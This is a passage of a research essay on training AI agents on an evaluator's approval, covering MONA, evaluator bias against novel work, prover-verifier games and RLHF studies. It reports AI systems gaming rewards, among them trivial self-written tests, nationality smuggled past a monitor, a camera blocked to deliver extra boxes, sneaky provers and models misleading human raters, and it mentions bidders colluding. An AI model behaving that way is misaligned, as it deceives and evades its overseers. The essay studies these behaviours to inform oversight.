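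When γ is zero, an action's later benefits affect the reward only if the evaluator foresees them. Suppose a quick software fix is worth 2 now and nothing later, while a thorough repair is worth -1 now and 5 later. The repair is better by 2 overall, but the agent will learn to do it only if the evaluator foresees more than 3 of the 5, or 60% of the later benefit. So a rough forecast is often enough, but the agent will be most likely to neglect investments whose benefits are hardest to see, much as Stein's companies did.

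AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund that started in July 2025. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund has £27 million, and its first grants include one for Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues to study incentives and information in the control of AI. Part of their project concerns "memory design", since developers can deliberately build an AI to forget things. Unlike an employee, such an AI could forget last year's bad review, and it would then have no record to protect.

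The paper by Bergemann, Koh and Morris, which came out of this grant, uses a static framework, as they acknowledge, so it can't show the effect of a shorter horizon. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) adds a framework in which what an agent reports and does today can change the rules it faces tomorrow, so the prospect of more or less freedom later is itself an incentive. A fully myopic agent wouldn't respond to that prospect. A developer who trains an agent to ignore the future removes a reason for it to manipulate later evaluations, but can no longer use later trust to reward honesty now.

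## Do evaluators mark down unfamiliar work?

In many of the models discussed so far, evaluators reason correctly, and agents conform because the evaluator can't see their evidence. Real evaluators may also dislike what they haven't seen before. An agent could then lose reward for an unusual proposal even after showing all its evidence. To demonstrate this bias, researchers have to compare familiar and unfamiliar work of equal quality, but they rarely know how good the work is.

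### Research proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals for work on endocrine diseases. Each of 142 accomplished medical researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals for likely impact, from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them.

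A librarian tagged every proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. They estimated that, other things being equal, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, which is about one standard deviation of all the scores. But a little novelty raised scores, and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals.

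Random assignment can't show that novelty caused the low scores, because novelty is part of the proposal and can't be assigned at random. The team controlled for topic, length and the proposers' publication records, among other things, in the 689 proposal-reviewer pairings with this information. They acknowledged that highly novel proposals might really be worse on average. But if that were the explanation, they found it puzzling that reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, since novel research should be riskier.

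The experiment gives firmer evidence about expertise, because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own research, with a gap of about one point between the closest reviewers and the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more flaws. Reviewers were therefore lenient towards work that was unfamiliar to them personally, even though they marked down work that was unfamiliar to everybody. When the team ranked the proposals using only the closest experts' scores, the average proposal moved by about 32 places out of 150. An evaluator from outside the field may therefore approve too much of what an agent proposes, and a larger panel would not remove a bias against novelty that all its members share.

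### Proposals and finished papers

Scientific journals don't seem to impose the same penalty. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) studied about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, and measured each manuscript's novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in its reference list were. The overall acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth of manuscripts was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth. Reviewers' recommendations varied little with novelty, but when reviewers were equally enthusiastic about manuscripts, editors favoured the more novel ones.

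The same study found a larger advantage for conventional work. Journals accepted the most conventional fifth of manuscripts 19.9 percentage points more often than the least conventional fifth. A manuscript can score highly on both measures, because novelty depends on its most unusual combinations and conventionality on its typical ones. Authors generally did best with a few unusual combinations in an otherwise familiar paper. Editors at the prestigious biology journal *Cell*, however, were less likely to accept conventional manuscripts.

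Teplitskiy and colleagues mention a theory that could explain why grant reviewers punish novelty when journals reward it. According to this theory, novel ideas do well when their authors have some means of persuading a sceptic. Authors can use results to do that in a manuscript, but a grant proposal contains only a plan. If this is the explanation, the grant competition is the better guide to approval-based training, where the evaluator has no results either. But the difference could also arise because the two studies measured novelty differently, or because authors don't submit their weaker novel papers to journals.

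Novel work can be slow to gain recognition even after its results are published. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tracked citations to 661,643 papers from 2001 for 15 years. They classed a paper as highly novel if it was in the top 1% of its field for citing new combinations of journals, with more weight given to combinations of journals from distant subjects. Over the full 15 years, highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field than papers with no new combinations. When citations were counted over less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited.

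Highly novel papers owed most of their eventual success to other fields. Their odds of being among the papers most cited by outsiders were 95% higher, but within their own field they were at a disadvantage for seven years and never gained a clear advantage. In 2004, for example, Denk and Horstmann published a way to slice and photograph brain tissue automatically inside an electron microscope. The method later helped scientists trying to map the brain's wiring, but the paper did not reach the top 1% in biology until 2012. A developer who wants an expert to judge an agent's proposals will probably hire one from the relevant field and need the verdict immediately, and novel papers did worst in their own field and in their early years.

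Even with 57% higher odds of becoming a hit, a highly novel paper rarely becomes one. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has about a 1.6% chance. Highly novel papers also had 15% higher odds of ending up in the least cited tenth. On average they received 16% more citations than papers with no new combinations, which seems to count against the idea that novel work is usually worse. But all these papers had passed peer review. If reviewers are harder on novel work, only the best of it gets published, which would raise its average citations. Wang and colleagues also counted a combination as new only if another paper repeated it within three years, which may have excluded some dead ends.

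### Ratings of AI answers

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) tested whether people who rate AI answers have a typicality bias, meaning they rate familiar-looking answers higher than equally good unfamiliar ones. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like things they have encountered before and to believe text that is easy to read.

The test used HelpSteer, a public collection of AI answers that people had rated separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues picked out 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with the same correctness rating. They then measured how typical each answer was by how probable it was according to a base model, which is a language model that has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant. Their formula for the reward is

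reward = true quality + α × log(original probability) + noise

where α is the strength of the bias. With two different base models, they estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for either figure.

Suppose the words of one answer are on average 1.65 times as probable as those of another, a difference of 0.5 in log probability. If α works as it does in the standard model of paired comparisons, raters would prefer the more typical answer about 57% of the time when the two are equally good. This is a mild bias, and part of it may not be bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may deserve its higher helpfulness rating. If clear writing also tends to be predictable, the method will count some of that deserved credit as typicality bias.

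### How training magnifies the bias

Even a mild bias in ratings can have a large effect on an AI model, because training increases differences in reward. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour. Write π₀ for the original probability of an answer, π for its probability after training, and R for its reward. Training then looks for the probabilities that maximise the average of

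R − β log(π/π₀)

where β sets how strongly the model is held to its starting point. At the maximum, this expression must have the same value for every answer, since otherwise the model could do better by moving some probability from one answer to another. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π shows that π is proportional to

π₀ × exp(R/β).

Now let the reward be true quality q plus α log π₀, ignoring the noise. Then π is proportional to

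π₀^(1 + α/β) × exp(q/β).

If two answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for both, so only the first matters. Suppose one was originally ten times as likely as the other. With unbiased ratings, α is zero and the ratio stays at 10 to 1. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the ratio becomes 100 to 1. If β is only a quarter of α, the exponent is 5 and the ratio becomes 100,000 to 1, so the rarer answer almost never appears.

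When the two answers are equally good, users lose variety but not quality. They lose quality when the rarer answer is better. The rarer answer must be better by (α + β) × log 10 for the model to give both equally often. If it is better by less than this, the model will usually give the familiar, inferior answer. When α equals β, this threshold is twice what it would be with unbiased ratings.

The estimate of 0.57 can't go straight into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, the average is the total divided by 100, so the matching α is 0.0057. If β is 0.1, the odds between two equally good answers of that length go from 10 to 1 to about 11 to 1. Long answers often differ in total probability by far more than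 a factor of ten, so the effect may not be negligible. But the estimate from HelpSteer doesn't establish an effect as large as the jump from 10 to 1 to 100 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much variety one model lost during training by asking it to continue the same poems many times. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. It fell to 20.8% after the model learned to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after it learned from people's preferences between answers. Preferences can therefore explain the second drop, which roughly halved the remaining diversity, but about 70% of the total loss came before the model had learned from any comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that some models produce answers that are too diverse for the task, and that training on examples can correct both too much and too little diversity.

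Users may also be able to recover the unfamiliar answers after training by changing the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about cars, it gave the same joke each time. In *verbalized sampling*, the user instead asks for, for example, five jokes with the probability of each. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, with little change in quality as scored by another AI model. In the poem experiment, verbalized sampling recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, while asking directly kept less than a quarter.

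But the model could recover unusual jokes because it had been trained on many of them before anyone rated its answers. An agent that has to discover a strategy by trial and error can't recover that strategy later if training discouraged it from ever trying it.

### Reward models and AI judges

A reward model may exaggerate the patterns in people's ratings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by rewriting AI answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. The study then compared AI evaluators' preferences with the majority vote of three people.

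The AI evaluators disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Across the five features, more of a feature made people slightly less likely to prefer an answer (an average correlation of −0.12) but made a strong reward model more likely to prefer it (+0.36). This pattern may have come from the training data. When only one of two answers in that data used a list or similar structure, human raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model could turn such tendencies into a general rule. However, people and reward models agreed fairly well about lists and favored flattery about equally. General-purpose chatbots acting as judges favored flattery much more than people did.

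Superficial features are distinct from familiarity, since jargon can make an ordinary plan look original and a numbered list can make a strange plan look orderly. An agent trained against a reward model that favors such features might learn to present its proposals differently without changing what it proposes. Developers can partly correct a preference for length or jargon, but this wouldn't necessarily remove a preference for conventional actions.

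AI judges could have that preference too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that AI judges give higher scores than people do to text the judge can easily predict. If training makes a model both write more predictably and prefer predictable writing, a model of the same kind would be a poor judge of originality. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by following two families of small (7-billion-parameter) open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through the stages of training. At each stage, the models wrote very short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

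The trained models' writing became more predictable. Measured with a base model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than their own base model's, and the trained Zephyr models' stories were 24% to 25% less surprising. But the trained models' judgments of which story was better hardly changed; no model's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. The stories came from only ten prompts, so the true shift could be larger, but it is probably no more than about 5 points, even for pairs that differed greatly in predictability.

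The study measured how much the preference grew with training, not whether it existed beforehand. OLMo-2's base model already leaned towards the more predictable story by about 2.6 points on a typical pair, while Zephyr's showed no clear lean. Training might also have a larger effect on bigger models, or on judgements about something other than flash fiction. Still, this study is the most direct evidence on whether training makes AI judges prefer familiar work, and the effect it measured was very small.

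Nik Khah and Bahreini checked each judge by offering it a story and the same words in random order. Every judge passed when asked which was better. When asked which was more creative, the two base models passed but every trained judge failed, and one Zephyr judge chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. That judge apparently took anything unusual to be creative, rather than marking down unfamiliar text.

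A follow-up experiment shows why it is hard to separate a bias against unfamiliar work from good judgement. Nik Khah and Bahreini wanted pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. Telling a Zephyr model to write something improbable made no clear difference. Making its word choice more random produced less predictable stories, but some no longer made sense. The two authors read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six of them. An evaluator who marked down the less predictable stories would usually have agreed with them.

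AI evaluators may also ignore novelty rather than penalize it. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews of scientific papers focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviews do. An agent trained on such reviews would have little reason either to avoid unfamiliar ideas or to look for them.

### When evaluators overrate novelty

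Human experts sometimes make the opposite mistake. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 natural language processing researchers to write one research proposal each, and had an AI system write proposals on the same topics. A program rewrote all of them in the same style, and 79 experts then reviewed them without knowing which came from the AI. The reviewers judged the AI's ideas more novel than the researchers', though perhaps slightly less feasible.

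The follow-up tested whether the ideas worked. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers, who spent about 100 hours each carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the main method. A new group of experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing who had come up with the idea. The average scores out of 10 were:

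| | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out | Experts' ideas, as proposals | Experts' ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI's ideas lost between one and two points on every measure, while the experts' ideas lost much less or nothing. Once carried out, the experts' ideas scored higher on average, though with so few projects this could be due to chance. Scores for the proposals were mostly a poor guide to scores for the finished work. Among the AI's ideas, proposals rated more exciting tended to receive lower excitement scores as papers.

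An agent trained on the first set of reviews would have learned to write proposals like the AI's, choosing *unfamiliar* actions that were no better than the experts' ideas and perhaps worse. The way the AI system selected its ideas may help explain the result. For each topic it generated 4,000 ideas, discarded duplicates, and had a language model rank the rest by comparing them in pairs. Picking the most impressive of many candidates tends to select some that look better than they are. If the language model ranked ideas highly for the same qualities that impressed the human reviewers, the reviewers' scores would have been too high as well. Approval-based training also selects for whatever impresses an evaluator, so it may have the same problem.

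These reviewers may have behaved more like the medical school's grant reviewers than it seems. The grant reviewers also gave higher scores for modest novelty and penalised only the extreme cases. They rated likely impact, whereas the reviewers in the studies by Si and colleagues had to score novelty separately, which may have encouraged them to see it as a strength. The AI system in those studies was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model far behind the current ones. Today's models may well have better ideas, but this doesn't mean that experts have become better at judging a proposal before anyone has tried it.

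Nearly all the evidence about AI concerns text, such as stories, chat answers and short research plans, rather than actions with serious consequences. Evaluators have good reason to be more careful with actions, because a bad payment or a deleted database can do lasting damage. The usual measure of familiarity, how well a base model predicts the text, may also miss how unusual an action is. A trading agent could describe a bizarre strategy in ordinary, predictable sentences. An evaluator who likes predictable prose might approve the strategy, while one who distrusts unusual trades would reject it however well the agent described it. To find out which kind of evaluator is more common, researchers would have to show people familiar and unfamiliar actions, both good and bad, and count which ones they approve.

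## What happens when AI systems are trained to satisfy an evaluator?

An evaluator who misjudges unfamiliar work can mislead an agent only through training, and some training methods give the evaluator much more influence than others. Several teams have trained AI systems to satisfy an evaluator and recorded what the systems learned, but most were looking for cheating, so their experiments provide more evidence about what approval prevents than about its drawbacks.

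### How MONA trains each step

Ordinary reinforcement learning passes later rewards back to earlier steps. MONA, the Google DeepMind method, replaces those later rewards with the evaluator's forecast, so the agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

r₁ + A₁

where r₁ is the immediate reward and A₁ is the approval, the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

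In training, the agent takes a step and collects any immediate reward, which is often zero. The evaluator scores the step's likely usefulness without seeing its results. The training procedure adds this score to the reward and makes such steps more or less common depending on the total. The reward for the next step doesn't affect how the procedure treats this one.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets a score for each. If it writes thorough tests, they score 0.9, but the program passes only half of them and scores 0.5. If it writes trivial tests, they score 0.8, and the program passes them all and scores 1. If later rewards count in full, ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the agent to write trivial tests, because their total is higher (1.8 versus 1.4). MONA trains the first step only on the score for the tests, so it teaches the agent to write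 thorough ones. The evaluator needs only a slight preference for thorough tests, and doesn't have to realise that trivial ones make it easier to cheat later.

Farquhar and colleagues proved a general version of this. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can gain by influencing any later state or reward, whereas a MONA agent can gain only by influencing the present state, reward and approval. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by making a single action look better than it is.

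They also proved that the method can train an agent to outperform its evaluator. Suppose a chess expert would win 60% of games from some position with his usual move, but 70% if someone else made a different move for him and he played on from there. If approval reflects these chances accurately, the agent learns the better move, even though the expert would never have thought of it. Repeating this at every position produces an agent that does at least as well as the expert.

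The proof assumes that the forecasts are right. If the expert would win 70% of games after the strange move but *expects* to win 40%, he will give it low approval and the agent will learn to avoid it.

### Three tasks where cheating paid

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same reward for each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

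In the first task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a simple programming problem and then a program to solve it. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was mostly the share of those tests it passed. Because the model was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve its performance.

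Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were correct but all had the same answer, and then a program that did little more than return that answer. The model earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on tests the researchers had held back. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but did better on the held-back tests. The researchers trained each method ten times with different random seeds.

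This result depended on more than the evaluator's instructions. In the AXRP interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't also write trivial tests, since they were correct too. Lindner thought the scoring model probably had some bias towards more comprehensive tests, much as a person would find ten tests with the same answer a bit weird. If the scoring model had judged only correctness, both kinds of test would have earned the same reward, and only the agent's existing habits would have kept it from writing trivial ones. The protection therefore came partly from a mild preference for normal-looking work, which could also count against a good action that looks odd.

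In the second task, the model read an invented loan application, rewrote it without the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Both agents soon learned to avoid the penalty. But the ordinary agent's summaries still conveyed the forbidden information in ways the monitor missed, and the agent scored higher than it could have without that information. Changing the nationality in otherwise identical applications confirmed this, because it greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but left the MONA agent's unchanged. The MONA agent scored about as high as an agent could while ignoring nationality.

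However, the monitor may have had little to do with the MONA agent's success. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still conveyed the information covertly. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. Nothing in the first step's reward encouraged useful summaries either, and Lindner suspected that the model already tended to write them. The experiment is good evidence that an agent stops preparing to cheat when the preparation is no longer rewarded, but much weaker evidence that approval can guide an agent through a task it doesn't already know how to do.

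The third task was a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for every move. A camera ended the game as soon as it detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to deliver only one. But an agent that first blocked the camera's view could deliver both boxes. If the honest solution took 10 moves and the cheat took 30, the honest solution would earn 0.9 and the cheat 1.7.

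Here the researchers varied the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize. When the evaluator's forecasts were perfect, an agent trained one step at a time delivered its single box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the forecasts, agents with very short horizons often failed at the task, and lengthening the horizon improved performance. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating. A developer can therefore rely less on a poor evaluator by lengthening the horizon, but the agent will start to cheat if the horizon gets too long.

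In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) started from data that the DeepMind team had released for a version of this game with a neural network. In those data, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect forecasts with a learned evaluator made from two simple models. One predicted how likely a move was to belong to the intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to belong to the cheat. In the best run, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games.

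Heath thinks insufficient training, rather than imperfect approval, probably explains this enormous drop in performance. The agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most versions only once. An agent that has barely learned to push boxes can neither do the job nor cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how well these agents would do with enough training.

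### The loss that nobody measured

In all three DeepMind tasks, ordinary training found a strategy that the evaluator missed, and that strategy was a cheat. None of the tasks contained a good strategy that the evaluator could not understand, so the experiments could not have detected whether MONA makes agents miss such strategies, as critics fear. Lindner told Filan that the paper hardly shows a tradeoff between safety and performance. MONA agents scored worse only on the flawed measure of reward, and in the coding task their actual work was better.

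The DeepMind team's claims about what MONA sacrifices in performance are therefore arguments, not measurements. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the method would be very unlikely to find Move 37, and they expect a MONA agent to earn less reward than an ordinary one almost by definition. In January 2025 they advised improving monitoring before resorting to MONA, unless even rare, disguised failures would be intolerable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They warned that training an ordinary agent against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because it selects for the failures that the monitor can't detect.

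Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that Move 37 is the best example. He said that Lee Sedol and the commentators found the move unusual but took it seriously, and that a top player of the time might have rated it highly. He thought some of AI's innovations in Go openings were harder for people to accept, because their merit becomes clear only after you play out about ten more moves. If he is right, a panel of masters given time to look ahead might have approved more of AlphaGo's strange moves than the DeepMind paper implies.

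Filan suggested testing this by training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and seeing how far it surpassed that amateur. Its shortfall against a program trained on wins would directly measure how much performance is lost by training on approval. Lindner liked the idea but had no plans to run the experiment. He also said his team had hoped to produce realistic demonstrations of the method but hadn't managed to, partly because training language models on long tasks was still hard when they started.

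Lindner was nevertheless optimistic that approval could produce agents well beyond human ability. He often recognises a student's research proposal as a great idea he wouldn't have come up with, so he expects an agent trained on his judgement to become a better researcher than he is. The experiments by Si and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because experts' scores for proposals were mostly poor predictors of how the projects turned out.

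Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always find the most rewarding strategy either. In a fourth environment, which Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two AI bidders competed in a series of auctions. They could have earned more by agreeing who would win each one and keeping the price low. Under ordinary training they tried several such arrangements, which raised their rewards, but they always returned to the competitive bidding that MONA also produced. The team attributed this to technical problems with the training. Still, how much reward is lost by training on approval depends on what outcome-based training would have found in practice, which may be well short of the best strategy available.

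### What legibility costs in school mathematics

One kind of loss is easier to measure in school mathematics, where every problem has a known answer. For *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get answers right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they had with the less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

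So outcome-based training made the model's work less legible here. To make it legible again, the team used a prover-verifier game, in which a large model (the prover) writes solutions and a much smaller one (the verifier) judges whether they are correct. In the main experiments, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. Real models only approximate a perfect verifier, which would accept every correct solution from an honest prover and reject every incorrect one from a dishonest prover.

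In each round of the game, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Then the prover learns to play two roles. It earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when it is "helpful" and with incorrect solutions when it is "sneaky". The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training for the next round, so a trick that worked once tends to stop working. After several rounds, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the helpful prover's were more often correct. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model also made the solutions clearer to people.

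But the helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only on answers, a difference called the legibility tax. OpenAI reported that the game produced half the accuracy gain of training on answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the final accuracies at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only on answers. On those figures, the helpful prover made twice as many mistakes.

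Part of the tax may come from the particular reward rule, which could penalize a correct but obscure solution more than a persuasive mistake. The team compared each solution's verifier score with the average score of other attempts at the same problem. If a solution was no more convincing than average, the prover received −1, whether or not the answer was right. If it was more convincing than average, the helpful prover gained the difference for a correct answer and lost it for an incorrect one. For example, the prover received −0.3 for a wrong solution that scored 0.3 above average, but −1 for a right solution that scored 0.3 below average.

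Kirchner and colleagues chose the rule because the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool under an alternative that put correctness first. They suspected that the helpful and sneaky provers had developed obviously different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics. They didn't ask people to judge solutions from this version, so nobody knows whether its tax would have been smaller.

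The verifier's size also matters. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the two models were the same size, the prover's solutions were accurate but still hard to follow. The loss of twenty percentage points in accuracy was measured on one task and within one range of model sizes, so we shouldn't expect the same figure elsewhere.

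The helpful prover also had an advantage over an agent in approval-based training, because a program checked every answer it gave. Kirchner and colleagues ran another version in which the verifier's score was the only reward. The prover eventually learned to convince the verifier with wrong solutions, and the team ended each round when accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on these failures generally delayed the collapse in later rounds, and for some verifier sizes the collapse no longer happened during the experiment. When nobody corrects a weak evaluator, training an agent for its approval can therefore produce convincing mistakes and reduce accuracy far more than the legibility tax does.

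### Why a solution can be rewritten and an action can't

Kirchner and colleagues thought their measurement might overstate the tax, because they had made the model's own working legible. One model could instead solve the problem by any method, and a second could turn the result into an explanation for the checker.

Kim and Lee tried this two years later. They trained a solver purely for accuracy, stopped training it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. The translator had to keep the solver's final answer. It earned more reward for convincing the verifier when that answer was right, and lost reward for convincing it when the answer was wrong. A sneaky translator, which received the correct answer so that it could avoid it, supplied the verifier with convincing mistakes to learn from. The accuracies on 1,024 new problems were:

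| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only on answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy, while joint training lost more than half of it. But the translator only had to copy the solver's answer to do this, and it copied the answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check. They report that the solutions generally became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. These results are encouraging, but they are much weaker evidence than the human tests in the earlier study.

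The 22.3% may also exaggerate how much joint training hurts performance. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the jointly trained model could not reason before it began writing its proof, which could explain part of its poor result. They also used small, old models, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the solver, and current models could behave quite differently.

Even if translation works perfectly for mathematics, it can't for most actions. A translator can replace a baffling page of algebra with a clear one without changing the answer, which is what makes the solution valuable. The working is there to persuade the reader that the answer is right. But an action is valuable for its effects, and replacing a strange action with a familiar one usually changes them. For example, if a translator had replaced AlphaGo's Move 37 with a move the masters recognised, the game would have been different.

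Some actions do resemble solutions in this respect. A programmer can often make a tangled program readable without changing what it does. But Kirchner and colleagues give the example of highly efficient code that is hard to read because of what makes it fast. A clearer version might be slower, and that loss of speed would be a legibility tax.

For other actions, a translator could leave the action alone and write a better case for it. This would help when the case rests on facts the evaluator can check, such as a short sequence of moves, but less when the agent's choice depends on many weak signals that don't add up to a short argument. Kirchner and colleagues mention face recognition, which people find easy even though they can't explain in words why a face belongs to a particular person. Training the translator would also require examples with known right answers, which may not exist for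 a business strategy or a foreign policy. So the translator removes the tax when the agent's work consists of answers with supporting arguments, but most of the problem remains when the agent has to act.

### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and approve inferior work because it looks good. MONA doesn't prevent this within a single step. Lindner told Filan that RLHF is "kind of MONA already", since developers typically use it to train a model on one response at a time.

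In the best-known test of this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged work from before and after training without knowing which was which, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

After training, the share of outputs that people approved was 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points higher, depending on the task and the source of reward, but correctness barely improved. People also became worse at spotting errors. On questions that the story model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. People spent slightly longer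 on the later programs, so they had not simply become careless.

The trained model's programs also became less readable, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. People who couldn't follow a program checked it with a few simple tests, which it often passed even though it was wrong. Wen and colleagues had rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests available, because their evaluators relied heavily on such tests. No person or reward model read the code during training, and nothing rewarded clarity. This is closer to outcome-based training with a poor measure than to an evaluator judging a proposal, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that approval pushes AI systems towards legible work.

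The experiments on stories have a more serious problem. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, although the stories average about 5,000. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the story at all. Because the model being trained usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward models lacked the information to check it, training could only make the arguments sound more persuasive.

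Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with the full text, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying flat. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement probably came from restoring the missing text. They didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the other experiments. In the programming task, the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense programs. They did not think this would explain most of the effect.

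*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. According to the reply, popular training software often shortens long texts, and the team deliberately withheld the story from one reward model to imitate people who don't have time to read a long article. But the original team's paper had presented the setup as standard practice and hadn't mentioned either feature. The critics don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they doubt that ordinary RLHF produces an effect as large as the one Wen and colleagues reported.

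The two sets of results are consistent if we consider what the evaluator could check. Models learned to persuade when trained on scores from a reward model with no access to the story, but learned mostly to answer correctly when the reward model had the whole story. This is one experiment with a small model, but it suggests that the information an evaluator has may matter more than whether the reward comes from approval or from outcomes.

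An evaluator's natural reaction to being fooled is to demand more proof before approving anything. A stricter evaluator would accept fewer persuasive mistakes, but would also reject more good proposals whose merit it can't confirm. Giving the evaluator more information, as Chandna and colleagues did, can reduce both kinds of error.

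## How large could the loss be?

No study has directly measured how much value an agent loses because its developers trained it on approval. A rough estimate is still possible using a simple model of an evaluator choosing between a familiar action and a new one, along with measurements of how well real evaluators judge.

### One new proposal

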